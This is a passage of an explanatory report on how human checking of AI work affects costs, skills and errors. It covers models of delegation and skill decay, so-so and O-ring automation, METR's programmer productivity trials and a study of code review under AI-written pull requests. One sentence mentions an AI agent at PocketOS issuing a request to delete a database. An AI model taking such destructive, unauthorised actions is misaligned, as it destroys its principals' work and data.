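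A better AI can lead more people to delegate without checking. Suppose a faster worker, also poor at checking, needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. With the 65 percent AI, he would lose 1.4 units by delegating and save only 1, so he works by hand and gets 75 percent of tasks right. If the employer upgrades to an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, he loses only 0.7 units by delegating, so he switches and his success rate falls to 70 percent. The same upgrade raises the slower worker's success rate from 65 to 70 percent, so the effect on the firm depends on how many workers of each kind it has. Once the AI is right more than 75 percent of the time, even unchecked delegation produces more correct work than either worker would by hand.

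Workers in the model tend to switch abruptly from manual work to delegation, because a worker delegates every task of a given kind if delegating is even slightly better for her than doing it by hand. An employer may therefore see careful manual work one month and none the next, after a small software update. Better training in checking can also backfire if it makes a worker confident enough to delegate but not good enough to catch most errors. In the model, paying workers for checks that the employer can observe reduces the harm, whereas a fixed bonus for success has mixed effects.

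Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effect visible, so they don't show how common it is. They also fit the model to records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases (44.7 percent), compared with 15 (39.5 percent) with AI and 14 (36.8 percent) for the AI alone. These differences could easily be due to chance. With AI, the clinician's average time fell from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds. According to the model, the clinician spent most of that time checking and detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues also assume that checking never turns a correct AI answer into a wrong one, although Dell'Acqua's recruiters often overruled good advice.

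### Practice for failures that rarely happen

A person can catch errors or take over only if she still has the skill to do so. Singh and colleagues model how a firm maintains that skill when its AI fails in a share *π* of cases. The firm decides how much of the work to route through an employee who is worse at it than the AI, which lowers current output but gives her practice.

Her skill grows in proportion to her share of the work, *h*, and to how often the AI fails, because failures are when she practises working alone. It declines in proportion to the share left to the AI. If *φ* is now the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of forgetting, her skill stays constant when *h* × *φ* × *π* equals (1 − *h*) × *γ*, which gives

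*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

In one of their illustrations, the learning rate is 0.5 and the forgetting rate is 0.3. She must then take part in 57 percent of the work if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. Bauer's figure of 92 percent for radiologists comes from the same formula.

These high shares depend on the assumption that people learn from failures. Singh and colleagues also consider other ways of learning. If employees instead learn from the cases the AI gets right, the required share at the same rates would be about 38 percent, however reliable the AI was. A figure such as 98 percent is therefore not suitable as a staffing rule. Simulators can also provide failures to learn from when real work no longer does.

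A more general problem is that the firm has less reason to pay for practice as the AI's failures become rarer, because the employee's skill is useful to it mainly when the AI fails. In the basic model, better output while the AI is working doesn't weaken this incentive, because her skill matters only when the AI fails. Competition for staff can help, since workers may prefer an employer that lets them build skills they can take elsewhere.

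*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help them look for errors. The organisation pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. After working for a long time, the checker fails.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
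|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker stops all routine practice, and its staff are barely better than untrained people when the checker fails. During these interruptions, it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the organisation with the worst checker. Over a long period that includes the interruptions, it misses 8.8 percent, compared with 15.0 percent. These results fit the narrower version of Norman's claim, that better automation makes the exceptions worse while total errors fall.

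An organisation that can't accept such a drop has to keep skill in reserve. In the simulation, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of errors during any interruption adds about 15 percent to the cost with the best checker and nothing with the other two. Some regulators already require this kind of practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.

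### So-so automation and weak links

Checking can use up most of what a machine saves. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Suppose a case costs $10 in wages to handle by hand. A machine does it for $1, but the firm also pays $6 in wages for checking and $2.50 in wages for correcting errors, for a total of $9.50. The firm saves only 50 cents per case, while workers lose $1.50 in wages.

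If the machine needed no checking, the cost would fall to $1. Workers would lose more of this task, but the firm could cut its price sharply, and the resulting demand might create other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry that mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation, because it displaces people without making anyone much richer. Norman's argument about accidents likewise implies that a partial improvement can be worse than a complete one.

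Errors in one step can also spoil work that people did well. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of steps whose qualities multiply together. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product takes ten steps to make and would be worth $1,000 if every step were perfect. If each step has a quality of 99 percent, the product is worth about $904. If a machine performs one step at 80 percent and the rest stay at 99, the product is worth about $731.

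The weak step also reduces the value of improving the others. Raising another step from 99 to 100 percent adds about $9.14 when the rest are all at 99 percent, but only $7.38 when one of them is at 80 percent. At PocketOS, a single request to delete the database made whatever the agent had done correctly before it worthless.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one step has more time for the others. Suppose a job has two steps, and a worker achieves 80 percent quality on a step with one hour and 95 percent with two. With one hour on each, the quality of the whole job is 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80). If a machine does one step at only 70 percent and the worker spends both hours on the other, it rises to 66.5 percent (0.70 × 0.95). A machine that is worse than the worker can therefore still improve the result. But if the worker has to spend the second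 hour checking the machine, and this only raises the machine's step to 80 percent, the quality of the whole job falls back to 64 percent.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms can't decide on automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes the value of automating the rest. Several tasks may be worth automating together but not separately. Workers' income can also rise under partial automation, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable.

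### When partial automation is the cheapest choice

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. An AI system improves with more data, more computing power and a larger model, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. At some point, paying people to handle the remaining work is cheaper than improving the system.

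Suppose a firm has 100,000 cases and pays $5 for each one the AI passes to a person. It can cut the share passed on from 20 to 10 percent for $10,000, from 10 to 5 percent for another $20,000, and from 5 to 2.5 percent for another $40,000. The first two improvements save $50,000 and $25,000 in labour, so both are worth making. The last would save only $12,500, so the firm stops at 5 percent. With a million cases, the last improvement would save $125,000 and be worth making too.

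Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision across 420 work tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. They found that a firm acting alone could profitably automate about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. If many firms share one system, more tasks become worth automating, and the system usually does most of each task. The economic case for partial automation therefore weakens as AI companies spread their development costs over more customers.

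The calculation also depends on knowing which cases need a person. In the invented example, the AI hands 5,000 cases to people, and the firm pays them to handle only those. If the AI gets 5,000 cases wrong without flagging them, somebody has to check all 100,000 to find the errors. At a dollar per check, that would cost $100,000 before anyone corrected an error. Partial automation is much cheaper when the machine can flag the cases it can't handle, which the partially capable systems in this reference can't reliably do.

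### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured whether AI saved programmers time once they had dealt with its mistakes. In early 2025 it recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks they had listed from their own work. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took about 20 percent longer with AI, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

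The trial measured total time, including writing instructions, waiting, and checking and correcting code, so it doesn't show how long checking alone took. It does show that a tool can write code quickly and still slow down an expert, who may not notice. These developers also knew their projects well, so they were already efficient without AI. In other experiments, developers completed isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI.

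METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimates that developers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that may have benefited most from AI. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025.

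If so, AI went from slowing these experts down to speeding them up within about a year, which would fit Norman's argument if the AI had become capable enough. The size of the gain is unknown. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

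### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Even if AI saves a programmer time, it can make more work for colleagues. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that somebody else reviews before it becomes part of the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

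| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Not all of the increase was due to AI, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

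Reviewers did at least as much work as before. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Some approvals without a comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

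AI-written changes also took longer to check when a person did review them. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to acceptance and received about 9 percent more comments. The AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways that He and colleagues did not measure.

Quality did not obviously fall when humans checked fewer changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse once people stopped reading every change. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors, or the human reviews they replaced may have caught few to begin with.

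But people reverse a change only after they notice a problem with it. If weaker checking lets more errors go unnoticed, the share of changes reversed can stay flat or even fall while hidden errors accumulate. A stable share of a growing total also means more failures, and reversals per developer rose by about 40 percent. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, although He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for old errors or new ones. Other firms may gain less from AI tools, because this company did not limit its spending on them and had many new code projects, where the gains were largest.

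The extra reviewing extends beyond one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, reports that 77.8 percent of respondents have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Some firms have responded by giving up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instructions to its AI agents, which state that people must not review code.

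Automated review removes the bottleneck, but the reviewing AI may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors human programmers make but only 20 percent of those another AI tends to make. A firm that tested it only on human errors would expect it to miss one error in ten, but it would miss eight in ten in AI-written code.
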